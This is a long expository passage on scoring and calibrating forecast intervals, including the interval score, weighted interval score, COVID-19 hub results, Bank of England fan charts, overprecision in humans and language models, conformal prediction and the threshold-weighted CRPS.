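The average of nine winters has a standard error of 5/√9 = 1.67, and the 80% confidence interval extends 1.28 standard errors on each side of that average. The 80% means that if the network recorded many sets of nine winters and calculated an interval from each, 80% of those intervals would contain the long-run average. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, refused to state a probability that one finished interval contains the true value. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, argues that standard theory does support such a statement, treating the confidence level as a forecast of the yes/no event that the interval contains the value.

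A Bayesian credible interval has a stated probability of containing the long-run average. To calculate one, the network has to specify a prior, which describes what it believed about that average before it saw the data. Here the prior was N(20, 5), which pulls the interval up slightly. A very vague prior would have given the same numbers as the confidence interval.

The prediction interval has to allow for both the uncertainty about the average and the scatter of a single winter around it, so the standard deviation is √(2.78 + 25) = 5.27. More data reduces only the uncertainty about the average. After 900 winters with the same average, the confidence interval would be 14.8 to 15.2, but the prediction interval would be 8.6 to 21.4, the same as forecast A's. If a planner used the nine-winter confidence interval to forecast next winter's demand, demand would fall inside it only about 31% of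 the time.

A scorer can also grade a prediction interval directly, because next winter's demand will become known. Nobody ever observes the long-run average.

### The point in the middle

In a normal curve, the mean, median and peak coincide, so the choice of point estimate is easy. They differ in a lopsided distribution, such as the earlier forecast with a median of 15 thousand deaths and a 68% chance that the actual number is within a factor of two of the median, so the best single number depends on how the scorer measures error.

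| Error measure | Best point forecast, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 19.1 (the mean) |
| Absolute error | 15.0 (the median) |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 9.3 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 24.3 |

Raising a point forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error by that amount for every outcome below it and reduces the error equally for every outcome above it. These effects balance at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. Squared error gives distant outcomes more influence, so the best forecast is the mean. Dividing the absolute error by the outcome gives small outcomes the most influence, so the best forecast is generally below the median.

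Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A statistician who knows how the value is generated reports its true mean for each day. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
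| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist has the lowest error on the measure in the last column. When the scorer divides the error by the outcome, the pessimist's average is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. The statistician has the best information but reports the mean, which is the wrong summary for these measures. The asset's value has a long right tail, so its median is less than half its mean. A statistician who reports the median gets an absolute error of 0.86, lower than any in the table.

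Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean. This matters in practice because 44% of respondents from businesses and organisations in one survey Gneiting cites used the error divided by the outcome as their error measure.

### From quantiles to an interval

A central 80% interval leaves 10% of the probability on each side, so its ends are the 10% and 90% quantiles. For a normal curve these are μ − 1.28σ and μ + 1.28σ. The interval is 8.6 to 21.4 for forecast A and 2.2 to 27.8 for forecast B. The outcome, 3.2, is inside B's interval and 5.4 below the lower end of A's.

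Other ranges also contain 80% of the probability. For the lopsided forecast, the central interval runs from 6.2 to 36.5. The shortest 80% interval runs from 3.1 to 27.7, with 1% of the probability below it and 19% above. An outcome of 3.2 would fall inside the shortest interval but outside the central one, so a forecaster needs to say which kind they are reporting. The rest of this section uses central intervals.

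### Why coverage is not enough

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the obvious test of 80% intervals, which is whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside them. They can do this by giving an interval from minus infinity to infinity eight times in ten and an empty interval the other two times.

Coverage can also mislead in less absurd cases. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three methods of making 95% intervals, using 100,000 intervals from each.

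| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quantiles for each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same long-run interval at every step | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods pass the coverage test, and the last has the narrowest intervals on average. But it achieves this by shrinking its interval to a single point when the next value is least predictable, which is when a user most needs a range. Coverage and average width alone would favor this method, whereas the interval score ranks the correct quantiles first.

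### The interval score

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Robert Winkler in 1972. For a central interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, the score is

The interval score (IS) is (u − l), plus (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or plus (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

The first term is the interval's width, which is a penalty whatever the outcome. The other terms penalize an outcome outside the interval in proportion to its distance from the nearer endpoint. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so this penalty is 10 for each unit of distance.

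| | Width | Miss | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 12.8 | 5.4 | 53.9 | 66.7 |
| Forecast B | 25.6 | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |

A would have scored better than B if deaths had been between 7.3 and 22.7 thousand, because A's interval is half as wide and the penalty for a small miss is less than the penalty for B's extra width.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Choosing each end of the interval is like the hospital network's ordering problem. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α if the outcome is above the new end, so the best upper end leaves a chance of α/2 above it. Likewise, the best lower end leaves a chance of α/2 below it.

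The trick of mixing endless and empty intervals fails because an endless interval has an infinite score. A milder version also fails. Suppose someone who believes A reports 15 ± 25 eight times in ten and the single value 15 the other two times. Their coverage is almost exactly 80%, but their expected average score is 48, compared with 17.5 for reporting A's interval every time.

The person asking for the interval has to set its level, because a forecaster who could choose would pick a low one to get a better score. Someone who believes A expects a score of 12.7 from an honest 50% interval and 17.5 from an honest 80% interval, and lower scores are better.

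### Garrabrant's version

*A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* (Garrabrant, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same rule for training people to judge their own uncertainty, for instance with trivia cards with numerical answers. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance from the interval to the true value, which is the interval score with α = 0.1.

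For quantities that must be positive, Garrabrant recommends measuring both the interval's width and the distance of any miss on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the lower end matters little, because a range from 1 to 1,000 is hardly wider than one from 100 to 1,000. With natural logarithms, A's 80% interval scores 10.8 (0.9 for width plus 9.9 for the miss), and B's scores 2.5.

A commenter tried the rule on the price of a Canadian stamp, which was 85 cents. With base-10 logarithms, an interval of 70 to 100 cents scores 0.15, and a needlessly wide one of 50 to 100 cents scores 0.30. If the commenter had misremembered childhood prices and answered 20 to 24 cents, the score would have been 11.06.

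The comments also raise some objections:

- Kevin Van Horn objected that only the logarithmic score is both local and proper, but later withdrew this. The interval score uses the distance to the outcome, and it only rewards honesty about two quantiles, not about a whole distribution.
- Another reader noticed that an interval of 8 to 10 gets the same score whether its author calls it a 90% or a 95% interval, if the true value is 10. That is true, because the two levels differ only in the penalty for a miss.
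- A third linked to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018), which argues that a training game may be better off with a rule that is not proper if users find it easier to understand. Greenberg proposes two such rules for intervals, designed around properties that user testing suggested were desirable.

Greenberg's argument is reasonable for a game people play to learn, but it applies much less to a contest with prizes, where somebody will look for ways to exploit an improper rule.

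### The weighted interval score

A single interval says little about the rest of the distribution, so the epidemic hubs ask for several intervals and a median. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. With K intervals and a median m, the formula in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* is

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½).

Weighting each interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends. The WIS is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all reported quantiles, which is the approximation to the CRPS used earlier. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median.

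The formula also splits the score into three parts. The interval widths make up the spread, or dispersion. Penalties for outcomes below an interval or the median make up the overprediction, and penalties for outcomes above them make up the underprediction. The table uses the median with the 40% and 80% intervals.

| | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 1.1 | 8.2 | 0 | 9.3 |
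| Forecast B | 2.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 7.3 |

B pays 1.1 more for its spread and 3.2 less for predicting too many deaths.

Teams that sent death forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub reported the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. With the median and these intervals, A scores 8.1 and B scores 6.5. Both scores are lower than the CRPS values of 9.0 and 7.3 because the hub's levels include extra quantiles near 0% and 100%, whose small pinball losses lower the average.

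Splitting the WIS into spread and penalties for misses can show why one model beats another. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* does this for two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, which forecast influenza one week ahead in 2016/17. KCDE had a WIS of 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA had 0.35. The two models had similar spread, so nearly all of the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for misses. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome and SARIMA's contained 88%, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80% despite its worse score.

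Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, used the weighted interval score (WIS) to award prizes in a public tournament in the summer of 2021. Participants either set the median and width of a skewed distribution for each of the next four weeks or forecast how fast the virus would spread, which a simulation turned into weekly forecasts. The organisers took logarithms before scoring so that weeks with many cases would not dominate the result. The participants' combined forecast performed about as well as the combined forecast of the European hub's models, although the comparison changed with details such as whether the scoring used logarithms.

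### How well the US hub forecast COVID-19 cases

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of these methods on case numbers in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They evaluated 9.7 million national, state and county forecasts, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. To make scores comparable, they divided each model's WIS by that of a simple baseline, which used the latest weekly case count as its median for each of the next four weeks. A ratio below 1 means a model beat the baseline.

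Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the nation. The hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, was among the few that beat the baseline at every scale. Only the ensemble and one other model, LNQ-ens1, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory.

Coverage was much worse than the stated levels:

- LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the outcomes at all scales. For others the figure was as low as 23%.
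- No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any scale.
- In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories.

If errors are normal and correctly centred, a 95% interval that contains half of the outcomes is about a third as wide as it should be. The models also missed turning points, such as the fall in cases in January 2021 and the Omicron surge that December, so width was only part of the problem. In the last set of forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the actual number of cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every forecast horizon, and the WIS was the highest of the period. The CDC then stopped posting case forecasts because of repeated low coverage during surges.

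The relative WIS and the coverage measure different things, so the ensemble could do well on one and badly on the other. It did better than assuming that next week would look like this week, but a hospital that planned for the top of the ensemble's 95% interval would have been underprepared in the weeks when planning mattered most.

### Fan charts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's fan charts show prediction intervals for a series of future dates as shaded bands around a central projection. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

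*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Bank built the charts. The Bank started with the distribution of its own forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan according to how uncertain it felt. It could also skew the fan if it thought inflation was more likely to fall on one side of the central projection. That projection was the most likely value, so in a skewed fan it was neither the mean nor the median.

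Bernanke accepts past forecast errors as a defensible starting point for the fans, even though they don't reflect later changes in the economy or in the Bank's methods. His main criticism is that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and so gave "a false sense of precision". The committee was also inconsistent in how it adjusted the fans for different variables. A wider fan for inflation should change the one for unemployment, but working out how would take hundreds of simulations, which he considers impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants his team interviewed saw little value in the charts as a way to communicate.

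The Bank's central projection also depended on assumptions that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices and that the government would do only what it had announced. In August 2022 it therefore forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although people generally expected that it would. A fan around such a projection describes what might happen under the assumptions, so scoring it against the actual outcome also tests the assumptions.

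Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts and publish its record of past errors, a discussion of the risks and some alternative scenarios. The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations (Bank of England, 2024).

The review did not test whether the fans were calibrated, but *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) did. It found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the economic growth fans less so. Statistical models that estimate each quantile directly did better in some respects, especially in the tails. The calibration result weakens the case against the inflation fans, since ad hoc adjustments matter less if the resulting probabilities are about right, but it doesn't address the complaint that few people looked at them.

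The Bank of England adopted a scenario-based approach in 2025. The February edition of its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out a central projection and scenarios in which the economy develops differently. In April, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios and no central projection. In *Central reservations*, a speech on that decision, Taylor could recall only one recent precedent, from May 2020. In November the Bank again gave a central projection, in which inflation rises to around 5% by the middle of 2027, and added two scenarios.

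Former members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee told Central Banking that scenarios suit uncertain times (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). Scenarios explain why the economy might depart from the projection, which a fan chart cannot do. But a scenario without a probability can't be scored, and a reader can't use it to calculate the chance that inflation will exceed, say, 4%.

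### What an interval leaves out

An interval gives the probability of a range but not how the probability is spread within it. The two-peaked forecast of a share price, with peaks at −5 and 5, has a central 80% interval from −5.8 to 5.8 and a median of 0. The normal forecast N(0, 4.56) has the same interval and median. The normal forecast gives a 49% chance that the price will move by less than 3, while the two-peaked forecast gives a 2% chance. Both forecasts get the same interval score, whatever the outcome.

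An interval reported without a median also hides skew. A reader who sees only 6.2 to 36.5 thousand deaths might take the midpoint, 21.3 thousand, as the best guess, although the forecaster's median was 15 thousand.

Like a list of quantiles, an interval gives no information about how far beyond its ends the outcome might fall. For example, a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it can be given the same centre and 80% interval as A. It then assigns a 3.7% chance to 3.2 thousand deaths or fewer, about four times as much as A does. Adding a 98% interval would show the difference, because it would run from 3.4 to 26.6 for A and from about −8.7 to 38.7 for the t distribution.

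## How often stated intervals contain the outcome

Intervals from both people and computer models are usually too narrow, a tendency psychologists call overprecision. The COVID-19 models whose 95% intervals missed half of the outcomes are an example.

### Students, executives and economists

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported the classic experiment in 1969, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Moore (2013), in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, recounts that they asked Harvard students to estimate quantities such as the number of eggs the United States produces in a day. The range between a student's 25% and 75% quantiles should have contained half of the true values, but these ranges contained only about a third. The students also gave 98% ranges. A review of such research, quoted on the finance website Daily Speculations, found that 20% to 50%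 of true values fell outside ranges of that kind, instead of 2%.

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey ran 40 quarterly surveys of American financial executives between 2001 and 2011. They asked for the expected return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high values form an 80% interval. The table divides 13,346 forecasts by where the actual return fell. The VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply.

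| Quarters | Below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The average interval ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. The middle 80% of actual one-year returns from 1950 to 2011 spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider interval.

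All the executives who answered in one quarter predicted the same return, so the thousands of forecasts cover only 40 outcomes, many of them overlapping. The 36% figure therefore has a standard error of about 8 points, but it is still far below 80%. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. Ben-David and colleagues asked the executives how many years a dollar that doubles annually takes to reach a million, and found no significant relation between errors on that question and interval width.

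Professional economic forecasters are also overprecise. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists divide probability among ranges of inflation or growth. A 2024 study from the University of California, Berkeley analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The economists were 53% confident on average but correct 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time (The Irish Times, *professional forecasters cant forecast*, 2024). The study found little sign of optimism, according to a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal* (2024).

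Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, reaches a milder conclusion about the same survey. Using data from 1982 to 2022, it compares the uncertainty that forecasters state with the typical size of their errors, whereas the Berkeley figures are hit rates. Stated uncertainty matches typical errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not beyond. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes the mismatch at longer horizons to forecasters underestimating how much conditions can change.

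Statistical models can also become overprecise as the horizon grows. *TinyCast* (2026) presents a small model that forecasts many kinds of time series without retraining. Its 80% intervals contained 83% of outcomes at short horizons, 60% at long ones and 68% overall.

### Language models

Researchers have tested the intervals of language models on facts, future events and data analysis.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions from a school science contest, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The model gives its interval in whole powers of ten. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Both tests concern existing facts, so the answers are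 credible intervals rather than forecasts.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested forecasts on 1,000 questions they wrote, which resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and let the models search a fixed collection of older news articles. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, instead had models analyse simulated datasets and estimate quantities such as a treatment's effect, with an interval around each estimate.

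| Test | Models | Stated level | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 | 90% | 62% to 79% |
| Leban and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

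The questions differ too much for the rows to show a trend. Within one test, more capable models usually do better. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10%. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally beat older ones from the same company. More reasoning had no consistent effect in Hobor and colleagues' test but usually helped in Qin and Andriushchenko's. Web search made Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate on the population statistics.

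Intervals also contained the outcome less often when the task was harder. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. In the simulated datasets, coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when they were most heavily corrupted.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a normal, log-normal or beta distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a given level of mercury in their blood, and scored the whole distribution. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3. For comparison, they used a simple statistical method to calculate a distribution from only five random records from the relevant group.

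The table gives each model's CRPS divided by that of the five-record method, so a number above 1 means that the model did worse.

| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |

o4-mini's distributions for American salaries were therefore less informative than five job advertisements. However, updating o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a better estimate than the records alone in about 70% of cases.

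The models were not always overprecise. Their distributions were too narrow for health and company finance, but too wide for salaries.

The results for people and for models come from different questions, so they don't show whether people or models are more overprecise. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) has designed a study to compare the two by having both state belief distributions.

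### Why a miss does not reveal the mistake

The Danish outcome of 3.2 thousand deaths fell outside forecast A's 80% interval, but it would have been unremarkable under a wider forecast or one centred lower. It is 1.2 standard deviations from the centre of forecast B, which has the same centre as A and twice the width. It is 0.4 standard deviations from the centre of N(5, 5), which has the same width as A and a centre 10 thousand lower.

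Coverage over many questions can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain 36% of outcomes, like the executives', and that errors are normal. The intervals may be centred correctly but only 37% as wide as they should be, or they may have the right width for a correct centre but all be centred 1.6 standard deviations off.

If the centres are always off in the same direction, nearly all the misses fall on one side, and shifting the intervals restores 80% coverage without widening them. Restoring it by widening alone would require intervals 1.9 times as wide. If the centres are off in random directions, misses fall equally on both sides, as they also do when the intervals are too narrow. The executives' misses were balanced, which rules out a constant bias but not random errors in the centres. Their central forecasts had no significant relation to the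 returns that followed.

The distinction matters less for a forecaster who can't predict the direction of the error. The width of a predictive distribution should reflect uncertainty about the centre, so the interval should be wider when the centre is often wrong.

### Explanations

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models leave out the tails. In their theory, a model uses only a slice of its full distribution, a different one for each request, and treats it as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval covers 99% of the slice, or 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% interval covers 59%. Coverage should therefore hardly depend on the level requested. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained 63% of answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, which is consistent with the theory, although other explanations could produce the same flat pattern. The theory also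 suggests a remedy, which Epstein and colleagues prove but do not test. The user requests the 99% interval many times, then takes the 0.5% quantile of the lower ends and the 99.5% quantile of the upper ends.

Some intervals failed because they were centred on the wrong value. On a set of American health statistics, the models in Hobor and colleagues' test gave a median estimate of 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Renda and colleagues' models tended to estimate too high, so too many true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions. In FermiEval, when a 99% interval missed, it missed by about four powers of ten on average. This estimate comes from the average score of 293 and the penalty of 200 points for each power of ten outside the interval, and a few wild answers may dominate it.

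The simulated datasets give the most direct evidence, because Leban and colleagues know the true answers. Of the intervals that missed, about 73% had a reasonable centre but were too narrow, and about 27% had a misplaced centre.

How often intervals contain the truth also depends on how the question is asked. A post co-written by the philosopher Mandelkern describes an experiment in which researchers asked for 80% intervals in two ways. Some people gave the interval directly, and 39% of their intervals contained the truth. Others gave one number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. This is logically the same request, but 57% of their intervals contained the truth.

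Language models show a similar gap. The 99% intervals that GPT-4o mini wrote contained the outcome 64% of the time. Epstein and colleagues also built 99% intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, and these contained the outcome 90% of the time, so the model's probabilities were more spread out than its written intervals.

Forecasters may also give narrow intervals because they prefer informative answers. An executive who predicted a stock market return between −13% and 29% would match the historical record but tell colleagues very little. Results from Qin and Andriushchenko weakly support this explanation. GPT-5.4's intervals contained 68% of outcomes when the prompt did not specify a level and 75% when they asked for 90% intervals, so its default intervals were narrower than its attempts at 90% intervals. The support is weak because a model that neglects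 the tails might behave in the same way.

### Widening and binning

The simplest repair is to widen each interval by a factor learned from past errors, as in Refsgaard's recalibration of individual forecasters. The statistician Andrew Gelman applies this to the Harvard result in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). For a normal distribution, an interval that contains a third of outcomes extends 0.43 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and one that contains half extends 0.67. The ratio is 1.56, so Gelman recommends writing down a reasonable range without thinking hard about its probability, then multiplying its width by 1.5. Tripling the new width gives a 95% interval.

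People who know they are overprecise may already have widened their intervals, so Gelman's procedure starts from the unadjusted guess to avoid correcting twice. Gelman tried it on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady. Widening the first range of 20,000 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale gave 13,000 to 150,000. Both ranges contained the answer, 89,214.

The psychologist Jon Baron replied that no mathematical fix would work consistently, because the problem is psychological. Alpert and Raiffa had also warned that the size of the error varies widely between questions and between people. A commenter suggested that the errors might follow a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails than the normal. In that case, tripling the width of a correct 50% interval would give one that contains 80% of outcomes, instead of the 95% it would contain under a normal distribution.

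Another fix is to change the question forecasters are asked. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge proposed SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates) in 2010. The forecaster assigns a probability to every range the quantity could fall in, and the scorer derives an interval from those probabilities. Suppose the ranges are 5 thousand deaths wide up to 25 thousand, with one open range above that. Someone who believes forecast A would assign them 2%, 14%, 34%, 34%, 14% and 2%. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives an 80% interval of 7.9 to 22.1 thousand deaths.

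This interval is about a tenth wider than A's own interval of 8.6 to 21.4, although the belief is the same. Some of the extra width therefore comes from the arithmetic, not better judgement. Hu and Simmons found that people who wrote a distribution usually became more confident. The Survey of Professional Forecasters already collects probabilities for ranges, and the economists it surveys are still overprecise. SPIES can produce better intervals, but it doesn't seem to remove the underlying overconfidence.

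### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the guessed widening factor with one calculated from past misses. It makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. The version in FermiEval works as follows, here for an 80% interval and nine past questions:

1. For each past question, measure how far the outcome fell outside the stated interval. An interval of 10 to 20 and an outcome of 26 give 6. An outcome inside gives minus the distance to the nearer end, so 17 gives −3.
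2. Sort the results. Suppose they are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, so that only three of the nine intervals contained the outcome.
3. Add 1 to the number of questions, multiply by the level and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth value, which is 6.
4. Move both ends of the next interval outwards by that amount.

Forecast A's interval of 8.6 to 21.4 becomes 2.6 to 27.4, which contains 3.2. If the stated intervals had been too wide, the chosen value would have been negative and the interval would have shrunk.

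The method works because the new question's miss is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case the adjusted interval contains the outcome. Higher levels need more data. A 99% interval requires at least 99 past questions, because with fewer, the value needed in step 3 is beyond the end of the list.

In FermiEval, conformal prediction raised coverage at the 99% level to about 99%. Epstein and colleagues reported a 54% fall in the interval score, but their detailed results show falls of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. Even so, the adjusted intervals were often of little use. Their average score at the 99% level was still 119, which is what an interval spanning 119 powers of ten would get if it contained the answer.

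Hobor and colleagues multiplied the width of each interval by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount, because some questions concern percentages and others salaries. They calculated the factor from past questions by dividing each error by the width of the stated interval. Coverage rose to near 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. With about 30 past questions in each group, the factor at the 95% level equals the largest of these ratios, so one bad answer can determine the factor for every later interval. The method also keeps the model's centre, so an interval centred on 18% can reach 40% only if it also extends to −4%, which is impossible for a percentage.

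### When the past is a poor guide

The guarantee holds on average over all questions, not for each kind of question separately. Applying one correction to all of TinyCast's 80% intervals would widen the short-horizon ones, which were already wide enough, and could leave the long-horizon ones too narrow.

Conformal prediction also assumes that past and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the questions is equally likely. This is reasonable in FermiEval, because Epstein and colleagues calculated and tested the correction on questions from the same collection. Forecasters can't draw future questions from the same collection as past ones, so the assumption may not hold for them.

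The executives' forecasts show how badly this can go wrong. If their errors were normal and correctly centred, intervals from the calm years would have needed to be 1.55 times as wide to reach 80% coverage, and intervals from the quarters with a high VIX 4.4 times as wide. Applying the calm-year factor in the high-VIX quarters would have raised coverage from 23% to only about 35%. The thousands of responses from the calm years would have given false reassurance, because the executives were all predicting the same few returns.

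A forecaster can recalculate the correction after each outcome and give recent questions more weight. The intervals then widen after a surge or crash begins, but this does not prevent the first misses.

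## Scoring forecasts of extreme outcomes

Forecasters face most scrutiny after a disaster they failed to predict. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists this case alongside headlines praising the economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases the public judged forecasts only after an extreme event, and the paper shows that this method gives the best scores to forecasters who always predict disaster.

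### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose each of 1,000 towns has a 1% chance of an earthquake, and ten towns are hit. One forecaster gives every town a 1% chance and another gives every town 100%. In the ten towns that were hit, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.98 and the second has a perfect score of 0. But over all 1,000 towns, the first averages 0.01 and the second 0.99.

The same thing happens with distributions. Suppose forecast A, N(15, 5) in thousands of deaths, is exactly right, and an alarmist always reports N(30, 5). Deaths exceed 25,000 only 2.3% of the time.

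| Forecast | Average CRPS, all outcomes | Average CRPS, only outcomes above 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A, N(15, 5), the truth | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| B, N(15, 10) | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| Alarmist, N(30, 5) | 12.3 | 2.1 |

The last column reverses the true order because selecting cases by their outcome favours forecasts that would be sensible only if the forecaster already knew the outcome was extreme.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome, and another used the same forecast with 2.5 added to its centre. The second forecaster's average absolute error was about four times as large over all outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the largest 5% of them (1.16 against 1.35). Scoring only extreme outcomes favours the worse forecaster most when outcomes are hard to predict, because a good forecaster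 then rarely gives extreme values much probability.

Scorers can safely group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, because the grouping then uses only information available at the time of the forecast. For example, they can take all the days on which a forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of a flood and count the floods.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Lerch and colleagues know of no obvious way to fix the evaluation of point forecasts so that it emphasises extremes. For distributions, a scorer can put the emphasis on thresholds instead of outcomes. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold x, and the threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each one by a weight w(x) first:

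twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

To focus on disasters, the scorer can set w(x) to 1 above 25 thousand and 0 below. The score stays proper because each Brier score is proper and the weights are fixed before anyone knows the outcome. The score includes every case, even those where nothing extreme happened.

| Forecast | Average twCRPS above 25, if A is true | twCRPS above 25 at the actual outcome, 3.2 |
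|---|---|---|
| A, N(15, 5) | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| B, N(15, 10) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarmist, N(30, 5) | 2.96 | 2.98 |

The alarmist now does worst, because in an ordinary year this forecaster pays for the probability placed above 25 thousand.

If thresholds below 25 thousand get zero weight, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because differences between forecasts below that level don't affect it. A scorer who also cares about ordinary outcomes should give the lower thresholds some weight or also report the unweighted CRPS.

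Weighting also doesn't make it easier to tell which of two forecasts is right. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses their likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their log scores. Lerch and colleagues conclude that tests based on the unweighted log score should generally have the advantage. A weighted score is useful when both forecasts are imperfect and the user cares more about errors in the tail.

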